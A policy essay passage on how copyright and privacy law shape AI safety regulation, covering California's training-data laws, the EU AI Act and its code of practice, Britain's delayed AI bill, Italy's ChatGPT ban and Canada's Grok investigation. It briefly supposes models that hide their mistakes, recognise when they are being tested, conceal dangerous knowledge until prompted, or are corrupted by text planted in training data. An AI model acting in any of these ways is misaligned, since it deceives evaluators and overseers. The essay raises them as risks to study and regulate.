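Safety advocates have good reason to care about the lawsuit's precedent, which may affect safety more than the training data summaries do. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, governments can usually require companies to disclose facts about a product if the facts are "uncontroversial" and the burden is modest. If the Ninth Circuit refuses to apply this test to a short account of training data, companies could use the ruling against laws that require them to publish safety information. A win for California would help safety advocates less than a loss would hurt them, because developers could still argue that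 their assessments of catastrophic risk are opinions, not facts.

Rights holders wanted more than AB 2013 gave them. In March 2025, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan presented AB 412, sponsored by SAG-AFTRA and groups of concept artists and voice actors. Under the bill, copyright owners could ask a developer whether and how it had used their work, and sue if the developer did not answer.

EFF opposed AB 412, arguing that small developers could not trace the ownership of everything in their data, so the bill would strengthen the largest companies. The bill stalled in the state senate in July 2025. EFF supports transparency in other settings, so its opposition shows how much the design of a disclosure rule matters. A start-up can easily describe its data sources in general terms, but it could need a large compliance department to answer every copyright owner.

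### What a safety researcher could learn

A safety researcher would want to know whether the training data included hazardous material, such as methods for making a virus spread more easily, and whether the developer tried to remove it. They would also want to know whether the data included questions from the tests used to judge the model, because a model trained on those questions can get a misleadingly high score. If the data included descriptions of safety tests, the model might also learn to recognise when someone is testing it.

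Private records in training data matter for both privacy and safety, because a model that has memorised people's medical histories or passwords could help a criminal impersonate them. Researchers would also like to know which other AI models generated part of the data, because a new model can pick up their faults. They need exact dataset versions to look for text that an attacker has planted online to make models misbehave.

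| What the researcher needs to know | EU summary | AB 2013 | AB 412 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hazardous material** | No: covers removal of illegal content, but most virology papers are legal | No: only a general account of data cleaning | Only to a publisher asking about its own papers |
| **Test questions** | No: most tests are far too small to count as large datasets | No | Only to the owner of the test |
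| **Private records** | Partly: which of the developer's services supplied user data | Partly: whether the data includes personal information | No |
| **AI-written data** | Yes: names of models on the market | Partly: whether the developer used any | No |
| **Dataset versions** | Partly: requires links, which developers often omit | No | No |

The clearest safety gain comes from disclosing AI-written data. Suppose researchers discover that GPT-5.6 tends to hide its mistakes. They know from OpenAI's summary that GPT-5.6 wrote some of GPT-6 Astra's training data, so they have a reason to check the newer model for the same habit. This small safety benefit is a side effect, because the Commission included the field mainly for other reasons, such as helping companies find out whether a rival had trained on their models' output.

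Under California's AB 412, a scientific publisher could have asked a developer whether it had trained on the publisher's virology journals, and the creator of a safety test could have asked the same about the test. Neither would have had to share the answer, and a publisher with a licensing deal might have preferred not to.

More detail in the public summaries would help with some of these gaps, but not all. A list of crawled websites might show that a developer copied a site full of virology papers, but not whether it later filtered out the dangerous ones. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, makes a related argument about accountability in general, that knowing what a dataset contains does not explain why the developer chose it or what else it considered. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares AI disclosure rules to nutrition labels and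 concludes that the rules often fall short of their aims.

Safety researchers may have little need for information about training data when they can test a model directly. To find out whether a model can explain how to grow a virus, for example, a tester can ask it. This information matters most where such testing is unreliable, such as when a model has memorised the test, or has learned something dangerous but refuses to reveal it until someone finds the right prompt.

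Some of the relevant facts should probably stay out of public documents. An attacker could use a detailed list of the hazardous papers that a developer removed as a reading list. Confidential access would often serve safety researchers better. After the 2023 deal, Communia proposed a similar approach for copyright, in which a trusted intermediary could let people inspect a non-public dataset under conditions. Copyright inspectors and biosecurity experts could use the same arrangement to search for different things.

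### Do copyright lawsuits make developers more secretive?

Lobbying by copyright holders has forced developers to disclose more about their training data, but copyright holders' lawsuits may have led developers to disclose less voluntarily. If so, copyright holders have hindered safety researchers as well as unintentionally helping them.

Developers used to publish more about their training data. In 2020, OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 listed five collections of text, with the number of tokens in each and its share of the training mix, and analysed how far common test questions overlapped with the training data. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI still checked exams and other tests for overlap with the training data but no longer described the datasets. A safety researcher could learn more from the GPT-3 paper, which OpenAI published voluntarily, than from the mandatory 2026 summary for GPT-6 Astra.

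Orr blames copyright litigation for giving developers a reason to be opaque. A published list of datasets can give an author the evidence she needs to sue. When Meta released its first Llama model in February 2023, its researchers wrote in a paper that they had used Books3, a collection of pirated books. In July, authors who sued Meta quoted that paper in their complaint. Less than two weeks later, Meta released Llama 2 and described its training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources.

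The timing is suggestive but doesn't prove much, since Meta must have written most of the Llama 2 paper before the authors sued. Meta may already have feared a lawsuit, or it may have had other reasons.

Competition is an alternative explanation for the drop in disclosure between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) attributes it to developers' wish to gain an edge over rivals. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 cited "the competitive landscape" and the safety implications of large models as its reasons for withholding details. These stated reasons are not decisive, because a company is unlikely to announce that it is hiding evidence from plaintiffs. But OpenAI published the report in March 2023, three months before authors first sued it over their books. It knew that lawsuits were possible, since programmers had sued it over a coding tool in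 November 2022.

Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose, offers some evidence for both explanations. In 2023 the average score was 37, and none of the ten companies earned a point for disclosing the copyright or licence status of its data, according to The AI Downside's *What an AI Model Card Actually Tells You* (2026), as one would expect if companies feared lawsuits. The average rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in 2025, although Stanford changed both the questions and the list of companies. In the 2025 edition, training data and the amount of computing power used in training were among the topics on which companies disclosed least. Competition can explain why companies withhold computing figures, but fear of copyright suits cannot, because using computing power does not infringe copyright.

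The trade secrecy argument is a more specific version of the competition argument. In its California case, xAI said that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports xAI's claim that developers spend significant time and money finding good data. The argument is plausible for which data developers choose and the proportions in which they mix it, since these choices can make one model better than another.

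The trade secret claim is less plausible for a general list of sources. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, Open Future argues that a completed form would reveal no meaningful secrets, because all the major developers train on nearly the same material: everything they can get from the public web. It suspects that companies are reluctant to admit this. xAI has also weakened its own case. Maynard, who compiles a dataset of the EU summaries, found that the company filed one for Grok 4.5 in July 2026, while it was still fighting California's law. The EU form does explicitly protect trade secrets, but California's law requires only a high-level summary.

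Most likely, competition started the secrecy and lawsuits have made it harder to end. If so, winning or settling every copyright case would not bring back papers like the one on GPT-3, because companies would still want to keep their methods from rivals. Safety researchers would do better to ask for confidential disclosure to a regulator, which would reduce companies' worries about both rivals and lawsuits. Some legal risk would remain, since a court can still order a company to hand over its records.

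## Copyright and safety duties in one package

Lawmakers sometimes bundle copyright and safety duties for AI developers in the same law, code or bill. Bundling can give a safety rule more defenders, because publishers who want the copyright clause may fight for the whole text. It can also add opponents and delay the rule. The EU bundled both kinds of duty in its AI Act and again in a code of practice. British ministers considered doing so in a bill on the most powerful models.

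### When an extra clause helps

Adding a copyright duty to a safety bill makes most sense when the bill would fail alone. For example, a bill might need 51 of 100 votes and have 45. If the copyright duty attracts ten legislators who care about musicians and drives away three who worry about start-ups, the bill passes with 52. A bill that already had 55 votes would not need the extra support, and an unpopular copyright duty could defeat it.

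Adding copyright to a safety bill can make it more likely to pass, but delay can cancel that benefit. Suppose the safety bill has a 40% chance of passing now, and adding copyright would raise this to 55% but lengthen negotiations. If there is a 20% chance each year that politicians lose interest, one extra year cuts the larger bill's chance to 44%, and a second cuts it to 35%, below the safety bill's original 40%. In the meantime, companies would release several more generations of models.

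Negotiators can also trade one part of a package for another. A government that dislikes both duties may accept the copyright clause in return for a weaker safety clause, and publishers would have little reason to object.

### France, Germany and Italy propose self-regulation

In 2023, EU negotiators used the term "foundation models" for models like GPT-4, on which companies build many products. The European Parliament wanted to regulate them through a new Article 28b of the AI Act. The article's fourth paragraph contained the duty to summarise copyrighted training data, so publishers who wanted the summary had a reason to defend the article.

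On 18 November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing these rules. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports that they wanted "mandatory self-regulation" through a code of conduct, with penalties only after repeated breaches. They argued that the risks came from how AI is used, not from the technology itself.

| | Parliament's position, June 2023 | Three-country paper, November | Deal, December |
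|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety** | All foundation models: assess and reduce risks | Publish technical sheets with intended uses and results of bias studies | Largest models only: testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| **Training data** | Summary of copyrighted material | No legal duty | Summary of all training content |
| **Legal force** | Binding | Code of conduct | Binding, with codes to help companies comply |

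Cultural organisations in all three countries opposed self-regulation. The French started early, with more than 70 bodies writing to the prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, on 29 September. In the Collectif de la création et des industries culturelles' *AI ACT* (2023), they asked France to support the transparency rules instead of rallying other governments against them. They also wanted a detailed list of the works developers had used, which went well beyond Parliament's summary.

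In Germany, Netzwerk Autorenrechte, an alliance of 15 authors' and translators' organisations, wrote to the leaders of all three countries. In the letter, *Wir fordern eine Bürger- und kulturfreundliche KI-Regulierung* (2023), the alliance counted violations of copyright and data protection as "safety incidents", which a biosecurity researcher would not have done, and complained that the three-country plan had no sanctions for such incidents.

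A larger German federation, representing about 140,000 creators and performers, sent its own appeal during a conference in Berlin, according to Initiative Urheberrecht's *11. Internationale Urheberrechtskonferenz* (2023). In Rome, 34 organisations insisted in FIMI's *Appello delle industrie culturali e creative, degli autori e degli artisti* (2023) that self-regulation could not guarantee clear and effective rules.

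Like safety advocates, these groups wanted binding rules, but mostly to secure one clause, the training-data summary. Adami, which manages French performers' rights, published a joint protest the day before the three-country paper appeared. *Intelligence artificielle : la transparence, condition fondamentale d'un modèle européen éthique* (2023) argued that France could not sacrifice transparency "even without" specific regulation of foundation models. A settlement was therefore conceivable in which France kept the training-data summary but dropped the safety duties.

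The copyright clause also gave the technology industry another provision to attack. In a November declaration on AI and copyright, Numeum (2023), the French technology trade association, described the AI Act as a product safety law and called its duties on foundation models excessive. Numeum was presumably implying that copyright belonged elsewhere.

### Who changed the December deal?

Negotiators settled the rules on foundation models within the first 22 hours of talks that began on 6 December. Agence Europe concluded that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed, but Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which monitors lobbying, concluded that the three governments had largely succeeded, with help from the start-ups Mistral, from France, and Aleph Alpha, from Germany.

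The two verdicts differ because they are based on comparisons with different texts. The deal was a victory for regulation compared with the November paper, because its duties were binding. But it was a retreat from Parliament's June position, because most safety duties applied only to models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Corporate Europe Observatory believed that GPT-4 was the only such model at the time.

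The result was fairly good for people worried about catastrophic risk. According to *EU policymakers reach an agreement on the AI Act*, a post on the forum LessWrong, they had hoped for rules on all sufficiently capable general-purpose models, including open-source ones, and ideally stricter rules for the largest. The deal included the stricter rules and exempted open-source models only below the threshold.

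Several groups have claimed some of the credit. EGAIR (2025), a European artists' network, told the Italian parliament that it had actively contributed to drafting the final text. ControlAI, a safety group, lists the defeat of the exemption among its achievements in *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act*. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* argued against voluntary codes on safety grounds, and Euronews (2023) reported that scientists and other experts had signed a separate open letter. Because so many people campaigned for the same outcome within a few weeks, nobody can isolate the effect of the authors' letters.

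Parliament also needed little persuading. It had adopted its position in June, and one of its lead negotiators, Brando Benifei, defended binding rules on 15 November, before most of the letters. Creative organisations later thanked members of Parliament for their "essential role", according to Cineuropa's *Las organizaciones culturales y creativas europeas dan la bienvenida*. Cultural groups may have made self-regulation harder to defend politically in Paris and Berlin, but there is no good evidence that they saved the safety duties.

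In the weeks after the deal, France threatened to withhold its support, and the copyright clause was one of its main objections. According to Communia's *AI Act* (2024), France complained that a public summary would expose business secrets and wanted a third party to handle rights holders' requests instead. Communia objected that this would make transparency a privilege for rights holders, who would mostly use it as leverage in negotiations with developers. Under France's proposal, safety researchers would also have lost access to the summary.

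The copyright clause had thus given France another reason to oppose the whole Act, including the safety duties. But the clause also produced a large campaign to save the Act. In Initiative Urheberrecht's *AI Act* (2024), the German creative sector asked the German government to approve the text without further restrictions. IFPI's *EU AI Act Joint statement from European creators and rightsholders* (2024), issued on 1 February by more than 200 creative organisations, urged every government to approve it. The statement called the duties on general-purpose models "light-touch" and did not ask for the safety duties to be removed.

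The governments approved the Act unanimously the next day. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* gives more mundane reasons for their agreement. Germany agreed after the Free Democrats, a party in its governing coalition, dropped their objections. France agreed after winning regular updates to the threshold for the largest models and a mention of business secrecy in a recital on copyright.

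The summary stayed public, which is the best sign that cultural groups had some influence, although the other governments may simply have refused to reopen the deal. France won concessions on both copyright and safety in the same bargain, and safety advocates can expect such trades whenever one text covers both subjects.

### A code of practice in three chapters

The AI Act states its duties for general-purpose models briefly, so the European Commission organised the drafting of a code of practice to explain how companies could comply. Independent experts in four working groups wrote the code, drawing on comments from nearly 1,000 participants, including AI companies, academics, safety organisations and rights holders. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025.

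The code is voluntary, as the law firm Slaughter and May's *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI Code* explains. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they obey the Act, while others must show this another way. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all developers of general-purpose models, but the safety and security chapter is only for those whose models pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. By signing, these developers promise to assess and reduce risks such as biological weapons and loss of control.

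The copyright chapter requires companies to adopt a copyright policy, respect opt-outs and avoid crawling known piracy sites. They must also reduce the risk that a model reproduces protected works and give rights holders a contact for complaints.

Two groups criticized the third draft in the same week of March 2025. In *Publishers, journalists, and film producers attack 'fundamentally flawed' plan*, Meyer (2025) reports that former negotiators of the AI Act thought the experts had heavily weakened the testing requirements for systemic risks. Days later, a coalition of rights holders said that "no code would be better" than the draft.

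The rights holders had several complaints about the draft. The only opt-out it strictly required developers to honor was robots.txt, a file that website owners use to tell crawlers to stay away, and which crawlers frequently ignore. Developers needed to make only "reasonable efforts" to avoid piracy sites, and they no longer had to publish how they complied with opt-outs.

Both groups wanted stricter rules, but the former negotiators wanted a better code, while the rights holders preferred no code. If the Commission had abandoned the code because of copyright, it would have lost the safety chapter too, and the rights holders would have set back safety advocates without taking a position on safety. The damage would have been limited, because the Act's duties would have remained in force and the Commission could have written common rules itself. But companies would have had less guidance on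 how to test their models.

Technology companies were lobbying to weaken the code at the same time. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) describes a Corporate Europe Observatory report on this lobbying and a letter of protest from the US government's mission to the EU. The final version contained less detail about what companies should include in their systemic risk frameworks, according to *EU Commission publishes its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Industry pressure is a more likely cause of this change than copyright, since rights holders had no interest in weaker safety tests.

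On 30 July, 40 rights holders' organisations rejected the final code, the Commission's guidelines and the form for training-data summaries in IFPI's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025). They argued that the Commission had largely ignored the people the copyright duties were meant to protect. One signatory was EGAIR, the network that says it helped to draft the Act. By contrast, the Ministère de la Culture quotes France's culture minister, Rachida Dati, as saying that the code fully reflected French positions on copyright, partly because signing it did not exempt anyone from copyright law.

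The dispute over opt-outs has continued. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that it is still unclear which machine-readable notices count besides robots.txt. Rights holders have also found support for rules outside the AI Act. The European Parliament's *Protecting copyrighted creative work in the age of AI* (2026) describes a committee report that called for payment, disclosure and a licensing market. If the Commission turns these proposals into copyright law, rights holders will have less reason to fight over the code, and safety advocates will lose possible support for it.

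### Meta refuses and xAI signs one chapter

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. He also warned that it would hold back advanced AI development in Europe, but he did not single out copyright.

On 31 July, xAI said it would sign the safety and security chapter but not the other two. The company said it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions were an overreach. The Commission accepted the partial signature and said xAI would have to prove in other ways that it met its transparency and copyright duties.

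Other large developers, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, signed all three chapters. Google signed despite worrying that the code departed from EU copyright law.

xAI probably signed the safety chapter because it was separate from the copyright chapter. If the company had been required to accept or reject both together, it might have rejected the safety commitments because of the copyright ones. It might also have signed everything, as Google did, to avoid extra attention from regulators. In that case, the separate chapters lost rights holders a signature without helping safety advocates.

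Meta refused to sign the code, and removing the copyright chapter might not have changed its mind. It could have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did two weeks later. Copyright was a sensitive subject for Meta, which authors were suing over pirated books, but its stated objections covered the whole code.

Signing also has a limited effect. The AI Act binds Meta and xAI whether or not they sign, and a company can sign a chapter and then follow it badly. A signed safety chapter is useful mainly because it gives regulators and outsiders specific promises against which to judge the company's conduct.

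Separable chapters therefore help safety advocates when a developer accepts safety duties but resists copyright duties. They help less when it is hard to get any text adopted. The code's chapters shared a timetable and needed the Commission's approval together, so a fight over one could still have delayed the others. Fortune expected the final draft in May 2025, but it appeared in July, less than a month before the Act's duties took effect. Companies, rights holders and the US government all objected, so it is hard to say how much of this delay was due to copyright.

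### Britain's delayed AI bill

Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Once in government, ministers planned a short bill that would have required those companies to hand over models for testing by what is now the government's AI Security Institute. They hoped to publish it before Christmas 2024.

The Guardian reported in February 2025 that the bill would not appear before the summer, because ministers wanted to align their policy with the new Trump administration. In June it reported a second delay, of at least a year. By then Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, wanted a "comprehensive" bill covering copyright as well as safety.

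Between these two reports, copyright became a serious political problem for Kyle. In December 2024 the government had proposed letting AI companies train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out, the plan that provoked the silent album. In March, according to Meyer, Kyle told artists not to "resist change".

Many of them resisted through Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent member of the House of Lords. She proposed amending the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was mostly about data sharing, digital identity and privacy rules, to make AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they had used. The Lords repeatedly voted for versions of this requirement, once by 272 to 125, and the government kept using its majority in the House of Commons to remove them. Ministers said they should first consider the responses to their consultation.

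The Lords gave way in June 2025. In return, the government promised a progress statement within six months and a full report on copyright and AI, with an economic impact assessment, within nine. Kidron did not get her disclosure duty, and the dispute delayed the data bill by about a month.

The delay was only a month, but the episode could have deterred ministers from introducing a narrow safety bill, because any bill about AI companies would have given Kidron and her supporters another chance to propose their amendments. Copyright can therefore slow a safety bill that doesn't mention it, which makes Kyle's decision to combine the two subjects easier to understand. The lack of an AI bill may also have helped cause the episode, since it left a data bill as one of the few places where Kidron could raise the issue.

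Copyright seems to have been only part of the problem. It doesn't easily explain the first delay, which came months before the dispute in the Lords peaked and which the Guardian's sources attributed to American politics. It is a plausible cause of the second delay, but anonymous briefings are weak evidence, and a government that wanted more time could also use a "comprehensive" bill as an excuse.

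The events of 2026 offer a better test of whether copyright was the main obstacle to a safety bill. If it was, a bill should have become easier after March, when the government's report on copyright was due and ministers backed away from the opt-out plan. But *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that ministers were still struggling in October to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

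The government did propose some safety powers that month, but in a different package. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the government added a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Safety advocates could therefore get part of what the 2024 bill promised by bundling safety with cybersecurity, which involves security agencies and has little to do with musicians.

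A committee of MPs wanted much more. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) identifies ten gaps in British AI safety policy, including no legal powers to access models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to stop dangerous development. None of the ten is about copyright, and the report covers digital rights in a separate chapter.

On 7 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, played down the prospect of a British AI law. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports his warning that such a law could cut the country off from the newest models. The same concern would apply to a safety bill without a copyright clause. Copyright probably accounts for some of the delay in 2025 but little of the delay since March 2026.

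## Privacy law as a source of halts, risk assessments and audits

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the EU had no AI law in force, but every member country already had a data protection authority that could stop a company from using personal data. Italy's authority used this power against OpenAI four months later. Safety advocates want regulators who can halt a dangerous model, read a developer's internal risk assessments and demand an audit. Privacy authorities can do all of this, but only in cases that concern someone's personal data.

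### Powers older than chatbots

Under Article 58 of the GDPR, a data protection authority can order a company to hand over information, inspect its premises and audit its use of data. If the authority finds a violation, it can make the company change its practices, erase data or stop processing, temporarily or permanently. For the most serious violations, it can also fine the company up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Act's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is lower.

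"Processing" covers collecting web pages, training on them and answering users' questions, so an order to stop it can take a chatbot offline.

The GDPR also makes companies assess risks themselves. Before a company processes personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, it must write a data protection impact assessment, which describes the plan, the risks and the safeguards. If the risk would still be high with those safeguards, the company must consult the data protection authority before it starts. Safety advocates want something similar before a developer releases a powerful model, though the assessment would cover different risks.

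### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed some subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their credit cards. Ten days later the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order that barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy.

The bug was only one reason for the order. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the authority also suspected that OpenAI did not tell people it was using their data, had no legal basis for training on it, generated false information about them and did not check users' ages. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, and the company blocked access from Italy.

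OpenAI and the Garante met by video on 5 April. Six days later, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) offered to suspend the ban if OpenAI met nine conditions, seven of them by the end of the month. Most were about notice and choice. OpenAI had to explain how it trained on personal data, let people object, and correct or delete false information about them. It could no longer cite its contract with users as the legal basis for training and had to choose between consent and legitimate interests. It also had to ask users' ages, plan a proper age check, and tell Italians through the mass media that it had probably collected their data.

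ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. By then OpenAI had published a fuller privacy policy, chosen legitimate interests as its legal basis and asked users for their dates of birth. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* notes that OpenAI had also added a form that let all European users keep their chats out of training. Correcting false statements about people proved harder, and OpenAI told the Garante that when it could not fix an error, it removed the person's details from ChatGPT's answers.

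None of the nine conditions required OpenAI to test whether ChatGPT could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. The age checks addressed a real danger to children, but not a catastrophic one. The ban also covered only Italy, which made sense for protecting Italians' data, but a criminal who wanted help with a virus could have used ChatGPT from almost anywhere else.

The documents OpenAI gave the Garante were probably the most useful result for safety researchers. OpenAI had refused to describe GPT-4's training data in its March 2023 report, but in November it told the Garante that more than 99% of the data for its models' main training stage came from public sources such as Common Crawl, and that it filtered out hate speech, adult content and spam. It also handed over its impact assessment. A privacy regulator thus obtained a basic account of the data by letter while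 EU negotiators were still arguing over whether the AI Act should require one. The Garante published OpenAI's answers a year later but left out a passage on filtering.

OpenAI completed the first draft of its impact assessment in February 2023, almost three months after it released ChatGPT. The company argued that the GDPR had not applied to it until Europeans began using ChatGPT, which it had launched as a "research preview". The Garante replied that a company must identify its legal basis before it collects the data. On OpenAI's view, a European authority could do nothing while an American company trained a model at home. This matters for safety because some of the risks that worry safety advocates, such as theft of the model, begin before release.

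No court has settled the question. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. The Garante cited the lack of a legal basis, as well as OpenAI's failure to report the bug to it, explain its use of data, check users' ages and run the earlier campaign properly. The Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026.

PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports that the court ruled the Garante should have sent the case to Ireland's Data Protection Commission once the Commission recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's European base in February 2024. OpenAI had set up the subsidiary six days before the Italian ban. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with its main EU office in one country answers chiefly to that country's data protection authority. The judge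 considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, so she did not rule on whether OpenAI had trained its models lawfully.

The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". That is a little harsh, since the Garante also fined the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million in 2025. In the ChatGPT case, OpenAI changed its product within a month of the ban because it could not otherwise return to Italy. OpenAI's fine came 19 months after the ban and changed little. For safety advocates, this suggests that the power to halt a service quickly is more useful than the power to fine its owner later.

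### Opinion 28/2024 and unlawful training

The Irish commission asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for a common position on AI models, and the board adopted one in December 2024. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) addresses when a model is anonymous and what happens if a developer trained it unlawfully.

The first question is important to developers because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. The EDPB rejected some companies' argument that a model contains only numbers and therefore no personal data. SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models* (2024) explains that regulators must decide case by case whether personal data is hard enough to extract. A developer can support a claim of anonymity with records of how it filtered the data and with the results of simulated attacks, in which a tester tries, for example, to work out whether a particular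 person's records were in the training data or to make the model repeat passages word for word.

Developers therefore have a legal reason to attack their own models and keep the results, which also modestly helps safety. But a model could pass all of these privacy tests and still produce instructions for making a toxin.

If a developer trained its model unlawfully, an authority can fine the developer, temporarily restrict processing, or order the developer to erase some or all of the dataset or retrain the model, according to CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*. *The EDPB Releases an Opinion on AI Model Development and Deployment* adds that an authority can order the model itself to be deleted.

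If an unlawfully trained model still contains personal data, an authority decides case by case whether its later use is also unlawful. Another company that wants to use the model should first check how the developer obtained the data. But if the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the original violation should not affect its later use, as A&O Shearman reports. An authority could still punish the developer for the training.

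Ordering a company to delete a model is one of the most drastic steps a regulator can take. The US Federal Trade Commission did this in 2021, when it made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete the face recognition algorithms it had developed with users' pictures. A safety regulator might want the same power over a model that can design viruses, though deletion would only help if nobody had already published or stolen the weights.

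Under privacy law, the grounds for deleting a model are the misuse of personal data, not the danger the model poses. An authority could order the deletion of a harmless model trained on stolen medical records, but not of a dangerous one trained without personal data.

### Canada's investigation of Grok

In late December 2025, xAI added a button to the social network X that made it easier to edit other people's pictures with its chatbot, Grok. Users soon began asking Grok to undress real people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including more than 23,000 of children.

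Canada's privacy commissioner began investigating on 15 January 2026 and published his findings in June in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026). X and xAI argued that users were responsible for what they asked Grok to make. The commissioner replied that even a fake picture of an identifiable person is that person's information. Because the companies had built and hosted the tool that used this information, they needed the person's express consent but had no process for getting it.

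The commissioner also read the companies' privacy impact assessments, which had failed to predict the scandal. xAI had considered the risk of occasional sexualised deepfakes "low", given its safeguards. It had thought about malicious users whose accounts it could block, but not about what would happen if large numbers of people made such images. It also had not separately assessed the Grok account on X, which it regarded as just another way to reach the same features. But that account posted its pictures in public, and most of the reported harm happened there.

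A developer could make the same mistakes with more severe risks. For example, it might test a model as a chatbot, then connect it to laboratory equipment without a new assessment because the model had not changed. The case also shows why a regulator needs full figures. X said its new safeguards had cut Grok's violations by about half, but the commissioner could not tell how many there had been originally.

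The commissioner recommended that the companies suspend the image tool until they could show that their safeguards worked. They refused, and he had no power to make them. They agreed to yearly audits of the safeguards by an independent third party, quarterly reports with statistics, and a formal process for anticipating privacy problems in new products. When he published the investigation's findings, he considered the complaint justified and still unresolved. In a news release, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada called for powers to issue orders and impose fines.

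Italy got quicker results because it could halt the service. But the Canadian audits should be a more useful model for safety rules, because the auditors must check whether safeguards prevent misuse, whereas OpenAI's changes in Italy mostly involved notices and forms. Samra (2026), a Canadian lawyer, concludes that AI developers may have to answer for harmful uses they could have foreseen. Safety advocates would like to apply that principle to weapons, but the commissioner's reasoning would not extend to them. He relied on the fact that each picture showed a real person, and instructions for making a virus more contagious usually contain nobody's personal information.

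European regulators are also pursuing X. The European Commission is investigating Grok under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) treats the case as a test of whether the EU can enforce its existing rules. Separately, the Irish commission asked X to stop training AI on information about other people that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. X confirmed that it had paused the practice (EconoTimes, *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, 2026).

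### California's assessments and audits

California requires routine risk assessments and audits. The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations, which took effect on 1 January 2026, require businesses to assess certain risky uses of personal information before they begin. These include selling personal information, handling sensitive details such as health data, and using automated tools to make important decisions about jobs, loans or housing. The business must weigh the benefits against the harm to people's privacy. It must send the agency basic information about its assessments, starting in April 2028, and a full report if the agency asks.

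An early draft of the rules would have done more for AI safety by also requiring an assessment when a business used personal information to train a model that could generate deepfakes or operate as a large language model. In 2025, after objections from business groups and Governor Gavin Newsom, the agency removed those provisions. The final rules cover training only for narrower purposes, such as face recognition and automated decisions about people. A chatbot company may still need to assess how it handles users' health questions, but it does not have to assess what its model can do.

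The agency also requires yearly cybersecurity audits of businesses that handle a lot of personal information. A business with annual revenue above roughly $26 million must be audited if it processes the data of at least 250,000 Californians, or sensitive data on at least 50,000. The largest AI companies almost certainly meet these thresholds. The auditor can be an employee, but must be independent of the people who run the security programme. Businesses with revenue above $100 million must finish their first audit by April 2028.

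| | Privacy risk assessment | Cybersecurity audit | Audit for catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main question** | Do the benefits of using this data justify the harm to privacy? | Does the business protect personal information from theft and loss? | Could the model cause mass harm, and would its safeguards hold? |
| **What makes it necessary** | A risky use of personal information | The size of the business and the amount of data | A model's abilities, or the computing power used to train it |
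| **Who does it** | The business | An independent auditor, inside or outside the business | Ideally outside experts with full access to the model |
| **Typical evidence** | Types of data, purposes, safeguards | Access controls, encryption, tests for weak points | Attempts to get dangerous help, defeat safeguards and steal weights |

The cybersecurity audit comes closest to what safety advocates want. Strong passwords and careful network monitoring make it harder to steal both customer records and model weights. But an auditor who follows the regulations looks at the systems that protect personal information. If a developer keeps its weights on separate servers with no customer data, the auditor may have no reason to examine those servers, even though a thief could do far more damage with the weights than with customer records.

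### Expertise, staff and precedents

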